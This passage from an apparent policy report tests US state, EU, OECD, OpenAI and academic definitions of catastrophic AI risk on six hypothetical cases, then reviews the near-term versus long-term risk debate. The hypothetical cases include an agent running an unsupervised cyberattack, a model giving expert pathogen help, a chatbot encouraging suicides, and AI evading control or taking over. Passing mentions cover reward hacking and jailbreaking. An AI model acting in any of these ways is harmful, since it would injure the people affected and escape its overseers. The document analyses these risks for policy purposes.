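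A drafter who starts from SB 53 can also change one clause at a time. Restoring "scheme, or course of conduct" would cover some cumulative harm but lead to more disputes over where one course of conduct ends. Restoring "assist in a cyberattack" would cover attacks under human direction, but it would also cover models that play a small part in ordinary hacking, so the definition would have to rely on its casualty and damage thresholds to exclude those cases. Indexing the damage threshold to inflation has almost no downside.

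Regularly reviewing the definition of catastrophic risk would be another easy change. California's annual review covers the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, but not catastrophic risk. The New York office and the Illinois agency that administer the other two laws may recommend updates to any part of them in their yearly reports, which start in 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

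## Testing the definitions on six cases

The six cases in this section are hypothetical. Three of them take the size of their losses from real events, none of which involved a frontier model. Each case is tested against the definition that California, New York and Illinois share, the EU's definition of systemic risk, the OECD's definition of an AI disaster, the severity threshold in OpenAI's April 2025 framework, and Bostrom and Cirkovic's 2008 scale of global catastrophe.

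Every AI system in the cases runs on a frontier model, because the state laws and the EU's rules on systemic risk would not apply otherwise. The state and EU definitions describe risks, but the cases describe events. An event therefore meets one of these definitions if a developer who foresaw it would have had to treat it as a catastrophic risk under the state laws or a systemic risk under the EU rules.

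### The cases

#### A faulty update halts airlines and hospitals

A security company lets an AI agent write and release updates for software on its customers' computers. One update contains an error, and millions of machines crash at once. Airlines ground flights and hospitals postpone operations for several days. Investigators trace no deaths to the outage.

On 19 July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed an estimated 8.5 million Windows devices, according to Microsoft. Parametrix, which insures against cloud outages, estimated that Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion.

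The $5.4 billion loss is more than five times the states' $1 billion threshold, but the threshold counts only damage to property or loss of it. Much of the loss was probably revenue and recovery costs, since the machines worked again once technicians had removed the bad file. Even if a court counted all of it, the outage would not meet the definition, because the agent did none of the three things on the statutory list. It did not help with a weapon, and its mistake was neither a cyberattack nor one of the four listed crimes. It also did not evade control, because the company had let it release updates. The outage would still not meet the definition if it had killed 60 hospital patients.

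The EU's definition fits this case better. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) lists major accidents and risks to critical infrastructure among the examples that signatories must draw on when identifying systemic risks. But a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and in 2024 a company caused this kind of outage without using such a model. A regulator could answer that nobody would let a weaker model release updates unsupervised.

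The OECD counts financial harm as harm to property, so losses of this size make the outage a serious AI incident. It is probably a disaster as well, because several days without flights or routine surgery would test a society's ability to cope. The losses are far below OpenAI's threshold, and below the $10 billion that Bostrom and Cirkovic considered too small for a global catastrophe.

#### An autonomous cyberattack destroys data worldwide

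A criminal tells an AI agent to cripple a software supplier, then leaves the agent to work without supervision. The agent finds a flaw, writes a self-spreading program and releases it through the supplier's updates. Within days, the program has wiped computers in dozens of countries.

NotPetya, which Russian military intelligence released in Ukraine in June 2017, did damage on this scale. *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (Greenberg, 2018) reports a White House estimate of more than $10 billion in damage. The shipping company Maersk alone had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs.

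This case meets the state definition. One release is most naturally a single incident, and wiped data is plausibly intangible property. Not all of the $10 billion was property damage, but just over $1 billion would be enough. The condition on human oversight is the least certain to be met. Setting a goal and walking away probably doesn't count as meaningful supervision, but an attack that a military unit planned and directed, as in 2017, would probably fall outside the definition, even if the unit used a frontier model throughout.

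The result under the EU definition is the same whether or not people supervise the model, because the Code's entry on cyber offence covers models that make large attacks easier for people. NotPetya hit Ukrainian hospitals, banks, power companies and ministries together, so a similar attack would also be an AI disaster. It would still cause only $10 billion in damage, a twentieth of the $200 billion that OpenAI's phrase "hundreds of billions" implies. The editors use $10 billion as an example of a loss that does not qualify on the 2008 scale.

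#### A pathogen release kills 2,000 people

A small group uses a frontier model to solve laboratory problems that its members had been unable to solve themselves, and releases a modified pathogen in a large city. The pathogen kills 2,000 people over four months.

The state definition fits this case best. The death toll is 40 times the casualty threshold, the model gave expert-level help with a biological weapon, and one release is one incident even if the deaths occur over months. The developer's best defence would be that the model only repeated public information, but that is hard to maintain if the model diagnosed why a particular experiment had failed.

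The EU Code's specified risks also include biological attacks and lowering the barriers for malicious actors. An outbreak would be an AI disaster if it filled one city's hospitals, but might not be if the same number of deaths were scattered over a continent. An outbreak that kills 2,000 people would probably leave many more seriously ill, so it meets OpenAI's threshold, which counts grave injuries as well as deaths. Its death toll is still far too small for the 2008 scale.

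#### A chatbot contributes to 60 deaths over a year

A popular chatbot encourages 60 users to kill themselves, one at a time, over a year. They live in different places, and in each case the chatbot is one cause among several.

Sixty deaths exceed the states' casualty threshold, but 60 separate conversations are not a single incident. California's attorney general might argue that the incident was the release of a faulty version of the model. SB 53 gives that argument some support because it requires courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes. However, the incident has to involve the model doing something on the list, and it is the developer that releases the model. Encouraging suicide is also not on the list, and California treats it as a separate felony from murder. The deaths would count only if "arising from a single incident" applied only to property damage, which is the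 less sensible reading. The developer would not have to report any individual death as a critical safety incident unless it had lost control of the model.

Under the EU AI Act, each death could be a serious incident, but it is debatable whether the pattern is a systemic risk. The Code's examples include public mental health, and it treats a model's reach as a factor that can increase systemic risk. But a provider could deny that these deaths have a significant impact on the EU market or depend on the most advanced capabilities.

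The OECD accepts that small incidents can accumulate into a serious one, but 60 scattered deaths would not be a disaster because they would not disrupt the functioning of a community. They are also far below the thresholds set by OpenAI and the 2008 scale.

#### Trading agents wipe out a trillion dollars of share value

In this hypothetical case, investment firms run trading agents on a few frontier models. One large sale sets off others, and US shares lose a trillion dollars in value in an hour. The Flash Crash of May 2010 erased almost as much, although prices rebounded within half an hour.

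The loss in share value doesn't count under the state laws, because SB 53 excludes it and the New York and Illinois laws repeat the exclusion. Losses on bonds or derivatives might count, since they are not equity. But reckless trading is not among the behaviours the laws list. The trading might qualify as theft by false pretense if the agents had deceived other traders on their own initiative.

The EU Code mentions economic security and lists poor coordination or conflict between AI systems as a possible source of systemic risk. A provider could object, as with the faulty update, that much simpler software has already caused such an event.

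The remaining verdicts depend on whether prices recover. If they recover by the afternoon, society has coped and there is little lasting economic damage. If the fall lasts and banks fail, the event is an AI disaster. A lasting loss of a trillion dollars is five times OpenAI's implied threshold, though OpenAI could still decline to track the risk by arguing that it is not "net new". That loss also falls in the range that Bostrom and Cirkovic left vague.

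#### Institutions hand over decisions until nobody can take them back

Over 20 years, banks, courts, ministries and utilities around the world hand their decisions to AI systems. No system malfunctions, but by the time the results become harmful, people can no longer resume making the decisions themselves without causing a collapse.

This case fails nearly every part of the state definition. It involves no single incident and perhaps no countable casualties or property damage. The systems did not evade control, because their users gave it to them.

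This case is probably a systemic risk in the EU, because the definition covers society as a whole and the Code's examples include concentration of power. The Code's entry on loss of control fits less well because it concerns people who can no longer direct, modify or shut down a model. Here, an engineer could switch off any one model, but institutions could not function without it. A provider who assesses one model before release would also struggle to detect a danger that arises from thousands of other organisations' choices.

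The OECD's definition covers a "circumstance" as well as an event, so the handover can be an AI disaster once it causes serious harm. Until then it is a serious AI hazard. OpenAI's threshold is based on deaths, injuries or economic damage, which the handover may not cause. The handover meets the 2008 definition if it seriously damages well-being across the world. It would then resemble the worldwide tyranny on the editors' list. If it is also permanent and drastic, it is an existential catastrophe.

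### The results

| Hypothetical case | US state "catastrophic risk" | EU "systemic risk" | OECD "AI disaster" | OpenAI "severe harm" | Global catastrophe (2008) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty update, $5.4 billion | No | Arguable | Probably | No | No |
| Autonomous cyberattack, $10 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Pathogen release, 2,000 deaths | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes | No |
| Chatbot, 60 deaths over a year | No | Arguable | No | No | No |
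| Trading crash, $1 trillion in shares | No | Arguable | Only if the fall lasts | Only if the fall lasts | Unclear if the fall lasts, otherwise no |
| Gradual handover of decisions | No | Probably | Yes, once it causes serious harm | Not without countable harm | Yes, if the damage is worldwide |

The EU column has no outright "no" because the definition is broad. In three cases, a provider and a regulator could reasonably disagree about the answer before the event.

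### Why the state definition excludes four of the cases

The single-incident rule excludes the chatbot deaths and the gradual handover, but deleting it would not bring either case in, because none of the four excluded cases matches the list of model behaviours. Returning to the broader wording of the July 2025 draft of SB 53 would probably not bring them in either, because the dangerous capabilities that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed did not include honest mistakes, harmful advice or reckless trading.

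For other kinds of harm, the single-incident rule can determine whether the definition applies. Suppose a model, acting unsupervised, commits a thousand separate thefts of $2 million each. Theft is on the list and the total is twice the damage threshold, but the thefts don't meet the definition because no single incident comes near that threshold.

Because of how the definition treats lost business, it may count two equally long hospital closures differently. A hospital that cannot operate for three days may lose a great deal of income without any damage to its property. If an attacker causes the same closure by wiping the hospital's records, the loss of those records may count as property damage. The definition therefore measures damage to computers and data better than harm to the people who depend on them.

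Excluding equity is easier to defend. A company that releases a better product can cut a billion dollars from its rivals' share value in a day without causing a catastrophe. Share prices also reflect expected profits, so a law that counted both lost profits and the resulting fall in share prices would count some losses twice.

Causation is fairly clear when one model writes the malware or solves the laboratory problem. It would be harder to establish in the trading crash, where each developer could argue that prices would hardly have moved without the other developers' models, and in the handover, where each model's share of the harm may be too small to be material. The New York State Legislature expressly preserved a large developer's right to argue that another person, entity or factor was responsible. The OECD's test of direct or indirect causation avoids these disputes because it doesn't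 require identifying a responsible developer. The test suits a body that collects statistics but would be too loose a basis for penalties.

The 2008 figure of 10 million deaths is 200,000 times the states' casualty threshold, and $10 trillion is 10,000 times their damage threshold. The toll of the pathogen release is 40 times the states' casualty threshold and one five-thousandth of the 2008 figure for deaths.

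This gap does little harm for some dangers. The state definition has no upper limit, so a developer who guards against a pathogen release that kills 2,000 people is also working against one that kills 10 million. The gap matters more for the gradual handover, the only one of the six cases that clearly could be a global catastrophe, because the state definition would exclude it whatever numbers it used.

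### A redrafted clause for the chatbot deaths

To cover the chatbot case, a drafter would have to change both the incident rule and the list of behaviours. The new words are in italics:

> arising from a single incident, *or from a series of incidents within 12 months that result from the same defect or failure of safeguards*, involving a frontier model doing any of the following:
>
> (A) to (C) [unchanged]
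>
> *(D) Encouraging or instructing a person to kill or seriously injure themselves.*

The 12-month period lets a regulator add the deaths together, and the requirement of a common defect stops the regulator from combining unrelated events just because they involved the same model. Item (D) adds the missing behaviour.

The series wording would apply to the existing items too, so the thousand thefts would now count if they had a common cause, as would a year of small autonomous cyberattacks. Many drafters would welcome this. But item (D) would need an exception, because it could cover a chatbot that explains assisted dying to a patient in a state where that is legal.

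The clause would also cover most very widely used chatbots. The World Health Organization counts more than 720,000 suicides a year, or about 9 per 100,000 people. At that rate, about 45,000 of a chatbot's 500 million users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. A defect that contributed materially to one in 800 of those deaths, or about 56, would pass the threshold, and serious injuries would count as well. Almost any developer of that size could foresee such a risk. The category would then include a permanent hazard of ordinary consumer products alongside rare events such as pathogen releases, and every duty tied to "catastrophic risk" would apply to both.

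Even then, unless the developer had lost control of the model, it would have no critical safety incident to report until the 51st casualty. Signatories to the EU Code, by contrast, report a single death within 10 days of learning that their model was involved. For harm that accumulates one person at a time, a separate reporting duty with a low threshold would be more useful than a wider definition of catastrophe.

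## Near-term and long-term risk: what divides them and whether the division holds

AI policy researchers and practitioners often divide AI risks into "near-term" and "long-term". Near-term risks are usually the harms of existing systems, such as biased hiring software. Long-term risks are usually those expected from much more capable systems, up to human extinction. Anyone who drafts a rule against catastrophes will hear the objection that it ignores harms already happening, or makes them worse by drawing attention away from them. But the labels fit some risks badly. The pathogen release in the previous section is as severe as the long-term risks, but it could happen this year.

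### How two research communities formed

The fear that machines might escape human control is older than AI research. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, traces it from the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863 to the mathematician Alan Turing in 1950, and then to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, who developed it after 2000 as a worry about superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities. Bostrom's best-known thought experiment imagines a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make paperclips. It kills everyone, without malice, because people might switch it off and their bodies contain material it can use.

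In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned such worries into a list of five engineering problems. One was reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. The field also drew heavily on effective altruism, as Roytburg and Miller recount in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025). Effective altruists look for ways to do the most good, often by calculation. Many people in AI safety also share the longtermist view that effects on the far future should dominate present decisions.

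AI ethics grew out of research on biased algorithms and out of science and technology studies, which examine how technology and society shape each other. Roytburg and Miller say that AI safety and AI ethics differ in how their researchers diagnose the harm a system does. Safety researchers tend to look for a badly specified goal, while ethics researchers tend to look at the institutions around the system and the old inequalities it reproduces. The two main AI ethics conferences both began in 2018, and by then some researchers in each field were criticizing the other.

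The argument became widely known in 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) describes the angry response from researchers who thought the letter dwelt on speculative risks and disregarded harms the industry was already causing. The critics included Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models.

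Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leading AI scientists and company chief executives signed it. Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google to speak about the danger, told CNN that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own.

A third group opposes the rules that both sides propose. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares one founding text from each group. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls for strict international control to prevent extinction, and the Distributed AI Research Institute wants communities to be able to refuse harmful systems. The investor Marc Andreessen, representing the third group, presents regulation as the enemy of progress. The first two groups disagree bitterly,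 but Bristow and colleagues point out that people in both support robust regulation and many of the same policy proposals.

### Five distinctions under two labels

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, showed that writers were using the two labels for four different things:

- capabilities: whether an issue concerns current AI systems or much more advanced ones;
- impacts: whether the consequences are immediate or reach far into the future;
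- certainty: whether people understand the issue well or have to speculate about it;
- extremity: whether the work covers harms of every size or gives priority to very large ones.

Each criterion is a matter of degree, and writers sometimes switched between criteria within one definition. In a 2017 career guide, the policy researcher Miles Brundage defined near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", and long-term issues by capability, as those that arise only or mainly when AI is much more advanced.

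A fifth distinction is who bears the harm. Prunkl and Whittlestone do not list it as a dimension, but they mention two disagreements about values that depend on it: whether people owe more to those alive today than to future generations, and whether to help the worst off first.

Applying all five to particular cases shows how easily they come apart.

| Case | System needed | When the consequences fall | Certainty | Severity | Who bears it |
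|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racially biased parole scores | Current and fairly simple | At once, possibly lasting for generations | Well documented | Grave for each prisoner | Mostly people who are already disadvantaged |
| Pathogen release with AI help | Current frontier model | Within months | Evidence for some steps only | From many deaths to a global catastrophe | Potentially anyone |
| Gradual handover of decisions | Current and future systems | Over decades | Mostly conjecture | Up to existential | Everyone, including later generations |
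| Superintelligence with a harmful goal | Far beyond human ability | At an unknown date, perhaps suddenly | Disputed | Up to extinction | Everyone, including later generations |

The parole scores are near-term by most criteria, but a longer sentence can damage a family for decades. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers were neglecting this combination of current systems and lasting effects. The pathogen release combines a current system and a short timescale with extreme severity, so people who sort risks by date will classify it differently from people who sort them by severity.

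Confusing the distinctions can also lead people to rebut claims their opponents don't rely on. In 2016, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni used a survey to argue that superintelligence was no threat because experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Nick Bostrom's argument for the threat didn't depend on superintelligence arriving soon. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about whether work on the problem was important and could achieve anything yet.

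Better evidence could settle some of these disputes, but not the one over whose interests should come first. Bristow and colleagues associate AI safety with utilitarian values, which favour protecting the largest number of people, and AI ethics with values that favour those who carry the heaviest burdens. Two people could therefore agree on every probability in the table and still choose to work on different risks.

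### The case against putting catastrophe first

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues make the most detailed argument that human extinction from AI is too speculative to be a global priority, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in the magazine Noema. They argue that AI systems depend on people for energy, chips and repairs, so a superintelligence would have a reason to keep people alive until mining, shipping, manufacturing and construction could all run without them. They describe each step towards such an economy, or towards AI control of weapons of mass destruction, as a "checkpoint" at which people could see the danger growing and intervene.

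This argument is narrower than the essay's title. Richards and colleagues accept that a flawed AI system of modest intelligence could accidentally help kill millions of people, for example if a state connected it to nuclear weapons. Their checkpoints work only if someone is assigned to watch them and has the power to act. A government convinced by the argument would still need some preparation for catastrophe. It would have to decide which developments to monitor and what to do when one occurred.

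A second objection is to calculations like Bostrom's, in which a small chance of extinction outweighs almost anything that affects only people alive today. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch, call this false precision. They argue that the probabilities come from asking experts about something unprecedented, not from repeated trials, as the odds of a coin toss do. They add that human rights don't fit into such sums, because no benefit to one group, however large, makes it acceptable to violate the rights of another. Richards and colleagues compare such calculations to Pascal's wager, in which the threat of eternal damnation makes it rational to believe in God however unlikely God's existence is.

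The objection applies to people who rank every cause by its effect on future generations. Loi and colleagues conclude that no real dialogue is possible with them, since their method will always put extinction first. But a rule against catastrophe can be justified without that method. The state laws in California, New York and Illinois count casualties among living people and damage to existing property, so people can support them without taking a view on the far future.

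Critics also argue that attention and money are limited. Richards and colleagues note that a government passes only so many laws a year, and that societies spend little on deflecting asteroids because more likely dangers need the money. Goals can also conflict directly. In their example, restricting the open release of AI models might keep a dangerous system out of the wrong hands, but it could also make AI less transparent and protect the largest companies from competition. A drafter who cares about all of these goals still has to choose between them.

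Finally, critics say that talk of extinction benefits AI companies. Loi and colleagues argue that the companies lose nothing by it, because their profits are safe if AI remains controllable and no longer matter if it does not. Meanwhile, safety research makes them look responsible. Joanna Bryson, an AI ethics researcher, called the extinction statement "openly regulatory interference" (quoted in Sætra and Danaher's *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, 2023).

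Company interests differ, though. Chief executives signed the extinction statement, but Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the Noema essay against it, is a vice president at Google, and Andreessen attacks precautionary regulation altogether. A speaker's motives are also not evidence of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. The complaint is more useful as a check on a draft law. Today's companies can support a law without taking on any immediate duties if those duties begin only when some far more capable system arrives, but not if they apply to models already on sale.

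### The case for taking unlikely catastrophes seriously

The extinction statement gives no reasons, but the usual ones are scale and irreversibility. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) adds an argument from ordinary risk management. The worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Emergency departments follow this rule when they examine many patients with harmless chest pain to avoid missing one heart attack.

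Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger. The night before its launch in January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied parts of the booster rockets, argued for hours that rubber seals might fail in freezing weather. NASA officials objected, Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, and seven people died. Given what was at stake, the managers needed very good evidence that the seals would hold, and the engineers did not have to prove that they would fail. Price concludes that people who dismiss the risk of extinction from AI carry a heavier burden of proof than those who raise it. He accused the journal Nature of overlooking this in a June 2023 editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI "doomsday".

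The difficulty is that anyone can make a danger sound important by imagining a large enough disaster. Price answers that the people worried about AI include leading scientists in the field, and that their estimates of the danger are far from tiny. The argument therefore depends on how much weight those estimates deserve. The rule also determines only when a risk deserves attention, not how much money to spend on it, and it gives no reason to neglect a parole board's biased software in the meantime.

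### Proposals to serve both

*Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2019) calls the divide a mistake because the two sets of issues are connected. Policies and research habits adopted for today's problems may shape how people handle later ones, so those who worry about the distant future have a reason to care about current rules. People who work on current problems could also use the forecasting and contingency planning of those focused on the long term.

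Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024), in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, apply the same idea to law. Red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, can reveal both toxic output and dangerous knowledge. Liability for present harms, such as self-driving car crashes, can teach companies to test more carefully in general. Once a regulator exists, legislators can amend its powers instead of starting again. Fear of catastrophe may also win votes for regulation from politicians who are less interested in discrimination or privacy.

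Some policy tools transfer between the two kinds of risk better than others. A laboratory can test before release whether a model gives expert help with a pathogen. Whether hiring software discriminates depends on who applies, how employers use its scores and whom they reject, which means much of the evidence appears only after release. A law that relies entirely on pre-release tests would therefore address the first harm better than the second, even if it named both.

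The two sides also disagree about particular measures, such as restrictions on releasing models openly. Tokson and colleagues argue that deterring open release could be a benefit of regulation, because open models are hard to regulate. Richards and colleagues cite restrictions on open release as an example of how a rule meant to prevent extinction can damage other goals.

Sætra and Danaher propose a method from corporate risk management. An organisation places each risk on a grid by likelihood and impact, then decides whether to tolerate it, reduce it, transfer it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. On their illustrative grid, runaway AI is unlikely but has a very high impact, while bias is extremely likely but has a lower impact. A chemical company uses this method to plan for both a possible spill next month and the eventual end of its carbon-intensive business, without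 having to choose between them.

Sætra and Danaher admit that some people would refuse to fill in such a grid because they see the choice of which risks to include as political. Bender has said that people who focus on extinction are "not natural allies" of those who work on present harms. For such cases, Sætra and Danaher mention a more modest idea that Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed in 2021. The two sides would cooperate on a few measures that both want, such as audits of algorithms or limits on military AI, without having to accept each other's reasons. This is probably the most practical of the proposals for a legislature, where members of a majority often support a bill for different reasons.

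### Catastrophe by accumulation

Placing each risk in its own square of a grid hides the possibility that one risk makes another worse. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that existing AI systems could aggravate other dangers to humanity. Kasirzadeh goes further, arguing that the harms usually called social or ethical could together produce an existential catastrophe.

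She contrasts two hypotheses. On the "decisive" one, an existential catastrophe is a single abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. On the "accumulative" one, many smaller disruptions wear down society's ability to recover until a further shock causes permanent collapse. The process has four steps:

1. Perturbation. Various AI systems cause limited disturbances, such as faulty automated decisions or a flood of fabricated videos.
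2. Propagation. The disturbances spread through existing connections, as when one trading error triggers automated responses in other markets.
3. Compounding. Disturbances from different sources strengthen one another. One system's errors become another system's data, and some effects loop back and feed their own causes.
4. Transition. Society becomes so fragile that a shock it would once have absorbed changes it completely.

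Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, surveillance is everywhere, and fabricated material has made rational public debate almost impossible. A cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents, and unstable financial markets collapse. People who no longer trust any source of information resist attempts to restore order, governments are too busy at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

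She compares this to climate change, in which individually trivial emissions add up to a significant total. If she is right, social harm and existential risk are, at least for some harms, different stages of one process, and preventing an early disturbance is a way of preventing a catastrophe.

Kasirzadeh first considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before, and humanity survived and rebuilt. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic does show that a local problem can spread worldwide. But most economies recovered, partly because the same connections that spread the disruption also carried vaccines and money. To support the hypothesis, evidence would have to show that recovery itself is becoming harder.

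The story also leaves it unclear how much the accumulation contributes, because a simultaneous blackout on three continents would be a disaster for a healthy society too. The accumulative hypothesis makes a distinctive prediction only if a healthy society would recover and a weakened one would not. Researchers could look for this difference on a smaller scale, for instance by comparing how quickly regions with different levels of public trust or manual backup recover from similar outages.

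Kasirzadeh also answers the complaint that nobody could track so many small effects. She regards the complexity as realistic and calls for monitoring and computer simulations, but she doesn't specify where the critical thresholds lie. Without those thresholds, a regulator can't tell a society close to collapse from one with ordinary problems. The failures of November 2026, when hurried security updates disrupted air traffic and banks, fit the first two steps but are weak evidence for the fourth.

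Kasirzadeh acknowledges that not every social harm has existential implications. The hypothesis most strongly supports work on harms that reduce the ability to recover, such as the loss of trusted information or of staff who can run a system by hand. A biased parole score may contribute very little to the collapse of civilisation, but it is still an injustice to the prisoner, and a legislator who wants to prevent it shouldn't have to argue that it poses an existential risk.

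She proposes a different form of governance for each of the two hypotheses. Central control of the most advanced AI would address decisive risks. For accumulative risks, regulators of finance, health, energy and other sectors would each monitor their own field and share their findings, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. The US state laws provide little monitoring of accumulative risks because their definition of catastrophic risk requires a single incident.

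### Does talk of catastrophe divert attention?

The claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms combines several claims about cause and effect, which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) separates. In one version, the talk creates hype and investment, which then distract from present harms. This is true only if the talk causes the investment and the investment reduces work on present harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the worry about extinction.

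Diversion could mean that the public cares less about present harms, that legislators spend less time on them, or that funders and researchers move elsewhere. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effect on the public in three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants in the United States. The second, in May, had 1,500 there and 1,500 in the United Kingdom, and the third, in June, had 4,800 in the United States.

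Participants read five news headlines with short opening texts, all about the existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI, depending on their group. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. In the later studies, they also rated how likely each harm was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

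The table shows the effects of reading about existential risk. The figure in brackets is a P value, adjusted for the number of tests. A P value is the probability of getting an effect at least this large if there were no real effect.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28 (below 0.01) | Not reported | +0.25 (0.01) |
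| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | Not reported | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not measured | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not measured | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Reading about existential risk made people somewhat more worried about it. In most comparisons, worry about immediate harms rose slightly or stayed the same. The exception was a fall of 0.42 in Study 2, which is in the direction the diversion claim predicts but narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level. The fall did not recur in Study 3. A rough calculation from that study's unadjusted P value puts the true effect between about −0.2 and +0.4, so a fall as large as the one in Study 2 is unlikely. Participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones regardless of what they had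 read.

These results count against the idea that a few alarming headlines make people forget about bias or job losses. They are weaker evidence about the effects of years of repeated coverage. Participants can also give both kinds of harm a 9, whereas a legislature with limited time may have to choose which bill to debate. The experiments did not observe legislators, budgets or grant committees. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the findings as evidence about individuals and leaves open whether funding and regulatory attention are affected.

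In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people. They argue that concern about AI rises when messages feature nearby harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, and that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public engagement. If so, extinction competes poorly for the public's attention, though warnings about it could still persuade a small number of officials and donors.

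AlgorithmWatch's evidence concerns those officials and donors. Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy, a funder with roots in effective altruism, directed $336 million to AI safety research. It also paid for a fellow in the office of Martin Heinrich in 2022, before he became one of four senators who led the US Senate's work on AI policy. This is evidence of money and access, but showing diversion would require knowing what the donors and the senator would have done otherwise. For example, donors who want to prevent extinction might have spent the money on pandemics instead of algorithmic fairness.

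A proper test would track hearings, bills, staff time and grants before and after a surge of interest in catastrophic risk, ideally in several legislatures where the surge differed in size. If work on discrimination or privacy fell where interest in catastrophic risk rose most, the critics would have a much stronger case. If both grew together, interest in catastrophic risk would look more like a way of getting AI onto the agenda, as Tokson and colleagues expect.

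### How separate the research is

Roytburg and Miller measured collaboration between AI safety and AI ethics researchers using 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They counted keywords to sort papers and authors into safety, ethics or a mixture, then mapped who had written with whom. They found that 83.1% of these collaborations were between people in the same category, compared with about 50% expected for two groups of equal size that mixed at random. Chains of up to five co-authorships connected 16.9% of the pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when they assigned the labels at random.

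The gap is real, but some of the study's other results are less dramatic than its language suggests. Roytburg and Miller stress that the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the fields. The figure is still 86.4% with random labels, mostly because a few people in any research network have many co-authors. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% fell into the mixed category, so many researchers evidently use both vocabularies, even if they seldom write with people who use only the other one.

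Co-authorship data can miss researchers who read and respond to each other's work. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) looked for this kind of engagement in 3,555 papers on AI ethics and AI safety. A language model scored how far each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. They classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged. Of the rest, 72 mentioned both fields' concerns but did little to connect them, 59 tried to connect them, and 32 attacked the other field's approach. Only 1.48% of ethics papers made such attacks, but that was more than four times the rate among safety papers.

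Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tensions between the fields. Their scoring can't show that the refusal is deliberate, because it puts papers that never mention the other field in the same category. A paper on how robots explore safely may simply have no reason to discuss racial bias, so the 95.4% figure is better evidence of specialisation than of hostility.

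The same papers show that ethics and safety researchers share some problems. Both study how models reach their outputs, whether benchmarks measure what they are supposed to, how people get around models' safeguards (jailbreaking), and whose values a system should follow. But they approach these problems differently. For example, an ethics researcher may want an explanation that helps a rejected applicant appeal, while a safety researcher may want to detect a dangerous plan inside the model. A regulator could ask developers for access that serves both purposes. Neither paper measured whether funding one field reduces funding for the other, so they can't settle the diversion argument either.

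### Whether "long-term" still describes catastrophic risk

Brundage's 2017 definition described long-term issues as those that arise when AI is "much more advanced than it is today". Current frontier models are much more advanced than those of 2017, so by that definition part of the long term has arrived. Officials and companies already treat some of these issues as current. California's law has required large developers to address biological and cyber risks since January 2026, and signatories to the EU's Code of Practice assess the same risks.

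Bristow and colleagues argue that both labels are inaccurate. Bias and inequality will not disappear soon, so "near-term" wrongly suggests that they are passing problems. Systems that are hard to control could do significant harm within a decade, or may already be doing so. "Near-term" can also come across as an insult, implying short-sightedness, while "long-term" can sound like self-praise.

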